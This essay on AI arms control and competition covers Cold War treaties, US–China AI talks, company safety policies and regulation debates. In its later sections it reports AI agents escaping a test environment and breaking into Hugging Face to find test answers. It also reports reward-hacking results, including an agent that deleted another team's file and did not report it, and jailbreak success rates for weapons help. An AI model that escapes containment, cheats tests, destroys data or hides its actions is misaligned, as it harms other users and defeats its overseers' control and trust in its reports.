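In December 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Many of these missiles travelled on trucks, so satellites couldn't reliably count them. The United States first proposed letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. According to Coe and Vaynman, American officials eventually decided they couldn't accept their own proposal because Soviet inspectors would have seen too much.

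The two sides settled for less access, with each allowed to keep permanent monitors at one of the other's missile plants. For the Soviet plant, the Americans devised a sensor that could show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Meanwhile, Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals' secrecy hid waste and incompetence more than it protected military strength.

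The State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) records how this worked in practice:

| | United States | Soviet Union and successor states |
|---|---|---|
| Declared sites | 31 | 133 |
| Missiles destroyed by 1991 | 846 | 1,846 |
| Inspections carried out, 1988–2001 | 851 | 540 |

Inspectors under the INF Treaty had remarkable access by earlier standards. In *The INF Treaty*, Lajoie describes leading an American team to watch the first Soviet missile being destroyed. When a rainstorm interrupted their measurements, several of them took shelter inside the missile's canister.

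The two governments did not trust each other when they signed. In September 1987, Reagan's advisers were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Vaynman thinks such doubts probably helped. A government that is sure its rival will cheat has no reason to sign a deal. If political change on the other side makes it less sure, a deal with strong inspections becomes a risk worth taking. This fits the models of mistrust, in which a state needs less confidence in its rival if it can catch cheating early.

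The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty had provided. Russia later complained that the treaty denied it weapons that neighbours such as China were building. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. The treaty allowed long flights from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft, and flights of under 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. The Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* reports that American intelligence thought Russia had tested the same missile both ways, which let it develop a banned weapon through tests that each looked legal.

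Russia denied this and made its own accusations, including that American missile defence launchers in Europe could fire cruise missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* reports that the two sides took their complaints to the treaty's commission but made no progress. The United States withdrew in August 2019, citing Russian cheating and China's missiles, which the treaty had never covered and which had given Russia a reason to want to leave too. The next day the US defence secretary said he wanted to deploy missiles of this range in Asia.

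The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which is sceptical of arms control, argues that the United States is usually reluctant to act on violations and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The INF Treaty partly supports this, since the United States took five years to leave after first accusing Russia of a violation. But the treaty also eliminated almost 2,700 missiles, and the tests that the United States complained about came more than twenty years after it was signed.

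A wider conflict between states can also disrupt inspections. Russia suspended its participation in the transparency measures of New START, a later treaty on long-range weapons, a year after it invaded Ukraine, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*.

### What the United States and China bring to AI talks

The United States and China have never had a treaty like these with each other. They have a shorter record of hotlines, pledges and talks, and the two governments give different accounts of it.

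American officials complain that China doesn't answer their calls during crises. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, and the US ambassador's calls to Chinese officials went unanswered for hours. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, even though the two militaries had set up a direct telephone link in 2008 for such situations.

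Chinese officials tend to see military contact with the United States as part of the wider relationship, and as something they can withhold when they object to American behaviour. China cancelled several military channels in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The following year it refused a meeting between the two countries' defence ministers while its minister, Li Shangfu, was under American sanctions. Some Chinese strategists also think a reliable hotline would make the American military bolder near China's coast, because it would make a collision there less dangerous.

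The two governments also disagree about a pledge on hacking. In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi promised that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its own companies, or knowingly support such theft. The pledge didn't cover ordinary spying. The security company FireEye later reported a steep fall in break-ins by Chinese groups, but the fall had begun in 2014, so the pledge can't be the whole explanation. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the pledge. China denied it and called the United States the worst offender, citing leaked documents that described American hacking of the Chinese company Huawei. The dispute is hard to settle because stealing a design for an army looks much like stealing it for a company.

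China's main grievance is the US chip controls of October 2022. The US government said they were meant to keep advanced computing away from the Chinese military. But a few weeks earlier the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that the United States should maintain "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. Beijing saw the controls as an attempt to hold back the whole Chinese economy and challenged them at the World Trade Organization. In March 2023, Xi complained of Western "containment, encirclement and suppression".

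This suspicion extends to AI safety talks. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports a warning from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster that such talks could become another way to contain the country. In the terms of the formal models, the chip controls were a costly signal, but they lowered China's estimate of American restraint.

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The American delegation raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese delegation objected to American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement. Thorbecke describes a two-year halt in official talks on AI safety before the governments said in 2026 that they would resume them.

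The one concrete agreement from this period came that November, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The promise required little of either government, since neither had said that it wanted to hand over the decision, and it included no way to check compliance. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classes the AI dialogue and incident channel of September 2026 as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps to reduce the risk of accidental escalation. She doesn't count them as arms control because they don't restrain either side's AI development. They could still be worth having, but given the history of the hotlines, the incident channel may fail when relations are at their worst.

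### Conditions for restraint, and cases that don't fit

Four conditions recur in the successful agreements, though none holds perfectly: limits each side can check, a tolerable loss of secrecy, rough parity and a shared fear.

Agreements between distrustful states have held best when each side could check the other's compliance. Governments mostly kept to the limits on launchers and atmospheric tests, which were visible from abroad, while the Soviet Union broke the ban on biological weapons, which were easier to hide, on a huge scale. But the United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969 without any way to confirm that the Soviet Union would do the same. American leaders could do this because they had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for biological ones. No government with a leading AI industry sees so little military use for AI. Checking also doesn't guarantee compliance,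 since the United States detected the Russian missile that violated the INF Treaty but Russia didn't give it up.

Secrecy also affects whether states reach agreements, although how much openness a state can tolerate depends partly on its leaders' views. Soviet leaders accepted inspectors in 1987 after changing their minds about what their secrecy was for. States may also fail to agree even when a deal would expose few secrets. This happened with a proposed ban on testing multiple-warhead missiles, largely because the superpower that was ahead saw an advantage in continuing to test.

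Parity helps explain why the Baruch Plan failed and why SALT succeeded, since the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in launchers by 1972. The 1963 test ban doesn't fit this pattern, because the United States then had several times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union. But the treaty left the Soviets free to catch up by testing underground. China, which had no bomb yet, denounced the treaty as a fraud designed to protect the existing nuclear powers, and tested its first bomb the following year. So the two sides may not have to be equal when they sign, as long as the agreement doesn't lock one of them into a weaker position. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) similarly argues that China won't accept a deal on slowing AI that leaves it permanently in second place.

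It is harder to say how much shared fear contributes. The test ban came less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, which suggests that fear may have helped. But Weisiger, in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, doubts that the Cold War's false alarms did much to make governments more open to arms control. Fear of atomic war was also widespread in 1946, when talks failed. Stalin doesn't seem to have feared the bomb much, and was much more concerned about not having one. Governments can also sign agreements to gain an advantage. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) shows that the Nixon administration wanted the 1972 missile defence treaty to serve American advantage as well as disarmament and stability.

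In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) suggests that the two countries set aside their disagreements about values and agree only on how to avoid catastrophes they both fear, such as losing control of AI that can build its own successors. This is a sensible place to start only if both governments fear losing control more than falling behind.

### Where AI differs from missiles

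The United States and the Soviet Union blew up or cut in half most of the missiles banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, with inspectors watching. But a developer can delete an AI model in front of an inspector and keep a copy elsewhere. Training runs may also be hard to detect. A nuclear test sends out shock waves or fallout that other countries can pick up, while a training run may look from outside like any other work in a data centre.

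In these respects AI is more like biological weapons, where dangerous work could pass for ordinary work. It also resembles anti-satellite weapons, which the superpowers tried and failed to limit in the late 1970s and 1980s. Many ordinary spacecraft could double as weapons, and inspecting them would have exposed military and commercial secrets. Peaceful nuclear programmes are also hard to tell from the early stages of military ones, but many countries accept inspectors at their nuclear plants because inspecting a reactor reveals little about the rest of a country's forces or economy. Inspectors examining frontier models might learn a lot about both.

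Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that a country with enough nuclear weapons to survive an attack and strike back gains little from having more, whereas nobody has found a similar threshold for AI. States can accept a cap more easily when exceeding it would bring them little benefit.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more hopeful, because training advanced AI takes thousands of specialised chips. He concludes that, with preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying an AI agreement would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed. This preparation would include developing ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and early work on a partial verification system that governments could quickly expand.

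SALT limited missile launchers because they were the part of the arsenal that satellites could see, and the superpowers got around the limit by putting more warheads on each launcher. An AI agreement that counts chips could fail in the same way, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of each chip.

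## How competition among AI companies has affected their safety work

No treaty limits frontier AI, and for years the main rules on dangerous models were ones that companies wrote for themselves. Companies can change these rules whenever they like, so the changes are a good place to look for the effects of competition. It is harder to tell whether a company cut its testing because of Google, its investors or China, and a treaty with China would help only in the last case.

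### Spending

At the start of 2026, Amazon forecast capital spending of about $200 billion for the year. Alphabet, Google's parent company, forecast $175–185 billion, roughly double its 2025 spending, and Meta forecast $115–135 billion. Not all of this money goes into AI, and the data centres used to train frontier models are also used to run cloud services and answer customers' questions. Still, Alphabet's forecast alone averages about $45 billion a quarter, two and a half times what Tencent and Alibaba together put into AI in the quarter Huxiu described.

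The reasons executives give for spending on AI depend on the audience. Amazon's chief executive told investors about strong demand from customers. Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that moving too slowly was the bigger risk for Meta. When President Trump hosted the White House launch of Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners for $500 billion of data centres, OpenAI promised to "secure American leadership in AI". The commercial and national reasons may both be sincere, but a company that expects to sell computing power would build a lot of it even if China had no AI industry.

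Investors haven't simply pushed for more. Amazon's shares fell after it announced its forecast, because many shareholders doubted that the money would come back.

Spending on this scale is evidence that companies are moving fast. It doesn't show that any of them did less safety work, although a company that has to earn back $200 billion loses more by releasing a model late.

### Shorter testing

The clearest evidence that competition cuts into safety work concerns the weeks before a release. In March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, the Microsoft executive Sam Schillace sent colleagues an email that the *New York Times* later saw. He wrote that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that point about things the company could fix later, because the first company to introduce a product usually wins in the long run. He was concerned with a lead of weeks over other companies.

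According to the *Wall Street Journal*, OpenAI's safety staff had nine days to test GPT-4o before its launch in May 2024 because executives wanted to present it before Google's annual developer conference. OpenAI announced the model the day before the conference opened. People involved told the newspaper that a later analysis found the model too persuasive by OpenAI's own standards. OpenAI has said that it cut no corners, but admitted that the launch was stressful for its staff.

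In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to examine its new models. Testers had about six months with GPT-4 two years earlier, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. The newspaper's sources blamed competition with companies such as Google, Meta and xAI, while OpenAI said that automation had made its testing more efficient. OpenAI's explanation is probably partly right, since the framework it published the same month combines automated tests with more detailed reviews, according to The Decoder. But automated tests check for dangers that somebody has already thought of, and may miss ones like those the GPT-4 tester described.

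The Chinese company DeepSeek may have affected the timing of one OpenAI release. After DeepSeek's R1 model drew wide attention in January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the new competitor and wrote, "we will pull up some releases". OpenAI's next model came out four days later. Altman had said before R1 appeared that this model was about two weeks away, so it's unclear whether DeepSeek changed the release date much. Even if it did, Altman was responding to a competitor's product rather than to the Chinese government.

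### Safety policies with exceptions for rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the rules it uses to decide which safeguards a model needs. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

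The condition about overall risk is weaker than it sounds. Once a careless competitor has released a dangerous model, a second dangerous model may add little to the total risk, so OpenAI could meet the condition by citing the competitor's release. A third company could then cite both releases. If OpenAI means to stay more protective than the competitor, safety standards would still fall, but more slowly.

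OpenAI has said that it may adjust its safeguards if a rival developer releases high-risk AI. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) linked this change to growing pressure on commercial developers to release models quickly. Fortune (2025) quoted critics including Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute. The clause would apply to Chinese and American developers alike, but OpenAI didn't mention a rival state.

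Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company defined levels of capability and the protections each would require. It promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those protections in place before reaching the next level. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. By October 2024 Anthropic had added a broader exception that allowed it to lower its safeguards if any other developer reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, since its own contribution to the extra risk would then be small.

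On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. The exception to that commitment, which at first concerned a rogue state, now covered ordinary competition. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to Semafor, an executive told *Time* that it didn't make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company also cited a lack of effective regulation.

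Anthropic attributed the change to other developers and the absence of regulators. It didn't cite its investors, but companies seldom do. Twelve days earlier it had announced $30 billion of new investment, and it would go public before the end of the year. A promise to stop training at an unpredictable time is awkward for a company raising money from investors. This makes investors a plausible influence, but doesn't show that any of them asked for the change.

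Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix of "Commitments Related to Competitors". According to *Time*, Anthropic still promises to delay development if its leaders think both that the company is ahead of everyone else and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. The leader behaves similarly in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where a team can take only as many safety precautions as its lead allows. But Anthropic decides for itself whether it is ahead, and with several companies near the frontier, it may usually conclude that it is not. Anthropic also issued three further versions of the policy by the end of May.

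Many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reported that some of them now regard any company's safety commitments as worthless. The *Wall Street Journal* had blamed competitive pressure, an explanation he thought left a lot out but wasn't wrong.

The criticism returned in November 2026, around the time Anthropic went public. The Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), in The Next Web, listed Tegmark, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker among the signers. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want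 AI to advance faster, and more than a thousand people had signed within a week. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised xAI, which competes with Anthropic. The signatures show that Anthropic lost a good deal of trust, but they aren't independent evidence of why it changed its policy.

### The warnings at OpenAI

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a start-up that hosts AI models. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test and went looking for the answers.

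Two employees warned OpenAI's executives that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* report. The executives replied that the tests had to move forward as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no further security measures.

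This is good evidence that a release schedule took priority over a safety concern, but it isn't yet evidence of competition. A schedule can come from a rival's plans, a promise to investors, or a manager who dislikes delays, and the published exchange doesn't mention any competitor or country.

Joshua Saxe, a security executive at another company, did blame competition. He said OpenAI's security was what one would expect of a laboratory that had grown at great speed and cared more about beating competitors than protecting its own systems. His comment appears in 杨 (2026), in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese summary of the same report. He was judging from outside, however, and other evidence points to older or more general causes:

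- Some employees had raised concerns about OpenAI's security practices before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026). The present contest over chatbots can't have caused those lapses, though it may have kept OpenAI from fixing them.
- OpenAI also failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping from tests in the weeks before the attack, as Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reported. Staff can miss a warning because they are in a hurry, but also because they don't understand what they are looking at.
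- Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed similar escapes. These companies compete with OpenAI, so a shared race could explain all the incidents. So could the fact that nobody yet knows how to contain such models reliably.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who often criticises the company, blamed weak security and sloppy training, and said the other companies weren't much better. OpenAI replied that it takes every safety report seriously and had slowed some of its research while it strengthened its testing.

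By late September OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models and announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026). So OpenAI was able to hold back a finished model despite fierce competition, once the danger had become public. It may have lost little ground by doing so, since it had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by mid-November.

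### When good practice spreads

Amodei accepts that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom, but argues that it can also drive a "Race to the Top". His main example is hiring. Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom joined because of a particular responsible practice. He asks each of these recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice drew them, and says those companies almost always take more interest in it after a few candidates do. He sometimes sees a similar effect among customers and in the media. Safety techniques can also spread because any company can adopt what another has published.

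Outsiders can't easily check the hiring story, and Amodei has an obvious interest in it, because it gives a safety-minded person a reason to build frontier AI instead of leaving it alone. He admits that although the leading company has the most influence over the others, it also makes the whole field go faster by staying in front. He writes that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for its mission.

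Safety policies are the best public example of a practice that spread from one AI company to others. OpenAI published the first version of its framework three months after Anthropic published its policy, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. According to GovAI, such frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. A voluntary practice at one company therefore helped produce rules that bind its competitors.

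In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The companies kept their safety frameworks, reports and tests but mostly dropped the promise to stop.

The difference is probably in how much a company has to give up. Publishing a risk report takes some staff time and may attract recruits. A company that pauses can lose its place in the market, and its competitors gain more by continuing than by pausing too. Anthropic's positions fit this explanation. Its February argument for dropping the commitment would be much weaker if other companies reliably followed a good example, because a pause by Anthropic might then have led them to pause too.

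### Different results in the same market

Competition does not determine the level of safety, since companies selling to the same customers end up at different levels. In December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests. One of the tests measures "reward hacking", or getting credit for a task by cheating.

The test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and the testers repeat each variant five times, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. In one run, an agent had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. These are some of the results for the 20 models:

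| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Google's three models cover most of the range of cheating rates. Competition can't account for that difference because the same company, with the same competitors, built all three, so training methods or the effort put into each model must matter a great deal. OpenAI had the lowest rate a few months after its agents had gained access to Hugging Face by cheating. Nationality doesn't explain the results either. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reported that open-weight models from Z.ai and Moonshot in China were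 among the worst, but so was one from the American chipmaker Nvidia.

However, customers notice when a model cheats, so competition may well reward companies whose models rarely do. Low cheating rates are weaker evidence that companies are taking precautions against disasters that would harm everyone.

Gray Swan's tests of safeguards against misuse come closer to that, measuring how often a single attempt to get forbidden help with a weapon succeeds. For chemical weapons, the rate was 1.4% with GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% with Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, it was 2.9% and 6.2%. These gaps are much smaller than the ones for cheating. Still, an attacker can try many times, so a rate of 6% isn't much of a barrier. Both companies evidently put some work into protecting people who aren't their customers. Fear of lawsuits, regulators and bad publicity may explain some of it, as may a sincere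 wish to avoid helping someone commit murder.

### American and Chinese companies compared

The most systematic comparison of companies' safety practices is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades nine developers from A to F. In the July edition, Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

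The grades in four of the six areas show where the companies differ:

| | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F |
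| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

American companies took the top four places, and all three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment. But Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai ranked above xAI, and did better than Meta on current harms. The five American companies ranged from first place to seventh, a wider spread than among the Chinese companies. Mistral, which is on neither side of the rivalry, came last. Being based in a country that fears losing a race doesn't seem to be enough to explain a company's low grade.

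The index's design gives an advantage to companies that publish a lot. One of the six areas it grades is information sharing, and the panel also considers companies' answers to a survey. Chinese developers have to register public chatbots with the authorities and test them for banned content, but little of that work appears in a form foreign reviewers can grade. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model behaves. Google, for example, placed third in the index but had the highest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test. The institute wants a ban on superintelligence, so its reviewers may also judge every company harshly on existential safety, where none got better than a D+.

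Competition inside China is at least as intense. In May 2024, after DeepSeek had released a very cheap model, ByteDance undercut the market, Alibaba cut one of its prices by 97%, and Baidu made two models free, all within about a week. Before the Lunar New Year holiday of 2026, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu together set aside about 4.5 billion yuan (over $600 million) for giveaways to attract chatbot users. These companies were competing with each other for Chinese users, which is hard to describe as a race against America.

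How competition affects Chinese developers' safety work is largely guesswork, because outsiders don't know what they spend on it. Low prices and scarce chips presumably leave less money and computing power for tests that don't attract customers. Publishing open weights helps a smaller company win users without spending much, but it has a definite drawback for safety, since anyone can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded and the developer can't take it back. Still, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments in December 2024. DeepSeek also added details about R1's safety to its *Nature* paper on the model after the journal's reviewers asked for more.

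DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but bans on advanced chips were. He described a foreign state's policy as slowing him down rather than giving him a reason to hurry.

### What companies reveal about their reasons

Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which publish a lot and have employees who talk to journalists. xAI and DeepSeek have escaped much of the criticism that Anthropic received because they never promised to pause. Leaks are also a biased source, since a model that got all the testing it needed is less likely to make the news. The evidence is therefore enough to establish that competition has sometimes shortened tests and weakened commitments, but not how often this happens or how much safety work companies would do without competitors.

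In the internal email and the staff accounts, the rival is another company, usually an American one. China appears mainly in public arguments, such as the Stargate announcement, lobbying against regulation, and Amodei's case against a pause, which rests partly on the danger of letting authoritarian states build AI first. Companies have a motive to exaggerate the role of foreign rivalry, because it is a more respectable reason than profit.

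A chief executive could think mostly about Google when setting a release date and still sincerely cite China when someone proposes a pause. Chinese models are several months behind, so an American company has no need to skip a week of tests because of China, whereas Google might release something tomorrow. But China would matter a great deal over a pause of a year or more.

Companies' support for safety rules may also be self-interested. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points out that the big American laboratories are warning about danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models take business from them. When several of their leaders called for slower development in September 2026, subscribers sued them, alleging collusion. A warning that serves a company's interests may still be true, but on its own it is poor evidence of what the company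 fears.

States can also affect a company's decisions when nobody at the company is thinking about those states. Anthropic blamed both its competitors and the lack of effective regulation when it ended its commitment to pause. If the US government held back from regulating because it feared falling behind China, rivalry between the two states contributed to Anthropic's decision, even though the company's stated worry was about other developers.

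## How US–Chinese rivalry has affected government policy on AI

American companies and officials often argue that the United States can't afford strict rules on AI because China would overtake it. If that argument has kept Washington from regulating, then rivalry between states has weakened safety work even at companies that worry only about each other. It usually goes like this:

1. Safety rules slow American companies down.
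2. China would not slow down with them.
3. A Chinese lead would be worse than the added danger of moving fast.
4. So the rules should wait.

*AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, a strategy paper by the consultancy American Global Strategies, is typical in listing overregulation among the main obstacles to American leadership in technology.

The argument is incomplete because a rule could delay companies by a week while the country is seven months ahead. Opponents of the rule also have to show that the delay is long enough to matter.

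### What safety rules cost

In November 2025, the blogger Scott Alexander tried to estimate the cost of AI safety regulation in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten). He looked at bills in California and New York and a proposed federal bill, which mostly required the largest developers to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help someone attack infrastructure or make biological weapons, and warn the government if they could.

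He estimated that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run similar tests, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year respectively. Even if a company had to spend $25 million, that would add at most 0.1% to the $25–75 billion he expected GPT-6 to cost. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would matter more, and suggested a total of 1% of training costs. He allowed another 1% for outside audits and chips that report their location, which safety campaigners would probably ask for next.

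Alexander estimated that the American advantage in computing power was ten to one, and that it was worth one to two years of progress. A 2% cost would cut the advantage to about 9.8 to one. If equal multiples of computing power are worth equal amounts of time, that loss amounts to between three and six days of progress.

In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). Thirty days is about a seventh of the average time gap that Epoch AI found between American and Chinese models. But a company can train its next model while officials examine the last one, so a review delays sales more than research.

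Alexander accepts that stricter rules would cost more. He thinks rules strong enough to slow American AI substantially may come one day, perhaps just as China solves its chip shortage in the 2030s. A draft bill in Congress would already let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Alexander's figures are a good answer to people who oppose testing and disclosure because of China, but they don't help much in judging a proposal to slow frontier development, because they estimate the cost of testing rather than the effects of a deliberate delay.

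Alexander also compares safety rules with chip sales. He cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of the computing power each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China if smuggling stopped, 10 times as much if it continued at the usual rate, and only about twice as much if Washington let companies sell China advanced chips. A 2% difference is trivial by comparison. Yet David Sacks, who opposed safety rules as the White House's AI adviser, also favoured looser chip controls.

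Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) suggests how such people could believe their own argument. Sacks defines winning as a world that runs on American technology, and some of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was near. On that view, selling chips is a way to win. But if no decisive system is coming soon, a few days' delay in training a model matters even less.

### Whether China would slow down

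China probably wouldn't slow its AI development just because the United States did. *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du, University of Technology Sydney, 2026) describes Washington's fear that slowing would let China catch up and Beijing's fear that slowing would leave it even further behind.

Still, the pace of Chinese AI development depends partly on American progress. Chhabra told the Senate that Chinese developers use "distillation", training smaller models to imitate larger American ones. If he's right, a slower American frontier would give them less to copy, so they would close some of the gap but progress more slowly than they do now.

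China also restricts its own developers. In April 2023 an executive at Palantir, a defence software company, argued against a pause in AI development by noting that Chinese models had to display "socialist characteristics". He was warning that Chinese AI might set the world's standards, but his example is also evidence that Beijing will burden its companies for goals it considers important enough.

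### Whether two states are racing to superintelligence

People who claim that China won't slow down often also claim that the Chinese state is racing to build superintelligence. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, challenged this second claim in 2025. He called the idea of a race for decisive strategic advantage, a lead so great that the winner could dominate everyone else, a "dangerous fiction". He thought it could also be self-fulfilling, because a government that believes others are racing will start racing too.

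Transformer draws on later work that he wrote with the article's author, so it isn't independent of him. It gives several kinds of evidence:

- China's AI+ programme, its main plan for AI, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI.
- The Chinese government hasn't gathered the country's computing power into one project, which a state-led attempt would need.
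- Z.ai had raised about $2 billion, including its share sale, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.
- China's top planning agency compares AI with steam engines, electricity and the internet, which spread through the whole economy and had no single winner.

This is fairly strong evidence about China's public priorities but weaker evidence about its intentions, since a state that can't get enough chips for a race looks much like one that doesn't want to race. A secret project also wouldn't appear in a five-year plan. The heads of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and the Chinese government could decide to back one of them quite quickly.

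People on both sides of the dispute can quote Xi Jinping's remarks to a Politburo study session in April 2025. Xi said China must "face up to the gap" and "firmly seize the initiative in AI", which Chhabra takes as proof of a national drive to overtake the United States. Xi also called for systems to monitor AI, warn of risks and respond to emergencies.

The US government has not consistently treated its rivalry with China as a race to build AGI first. According to Transformer, senior Biden officials came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would keep a lasting advantage. Under Trump, however, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". The administration's website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, describes "a race to achieve global dominance" that the country with the largest AI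 "ecosystem" will win. This is a contest for customers and influence, in which a country can usually recover from being a few months late.

Kulacki (2025), in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, is also sceptical that there is a desperate race to build superintelligence. But two states can race while pursuing different goals. Washington wants to stay ahead in models, and Beijing wants its own chips before Washington can cut off more of its supply. Each is probably moving faster than it would without the other. There is good evidence for this kind of race, and much less for a race to superintelligence.

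### Whether a Chinese lead would be worse

Chhabra argues that a China with equal or better AI would gain advantages in every kind of military and intelligence work, and he takes the mass surveillance in Xinjiang as a sign of how the Communist Party would use such AI. He also describes a September 2025 attack in which, according to Anthropic, Chinese state-sponsored hackers used its Claude model against about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80–90% of the tactical work on its own. He says that leading Chinese developers don't normally publish tests for misalignment, so outsiders can't tell how careful they are.

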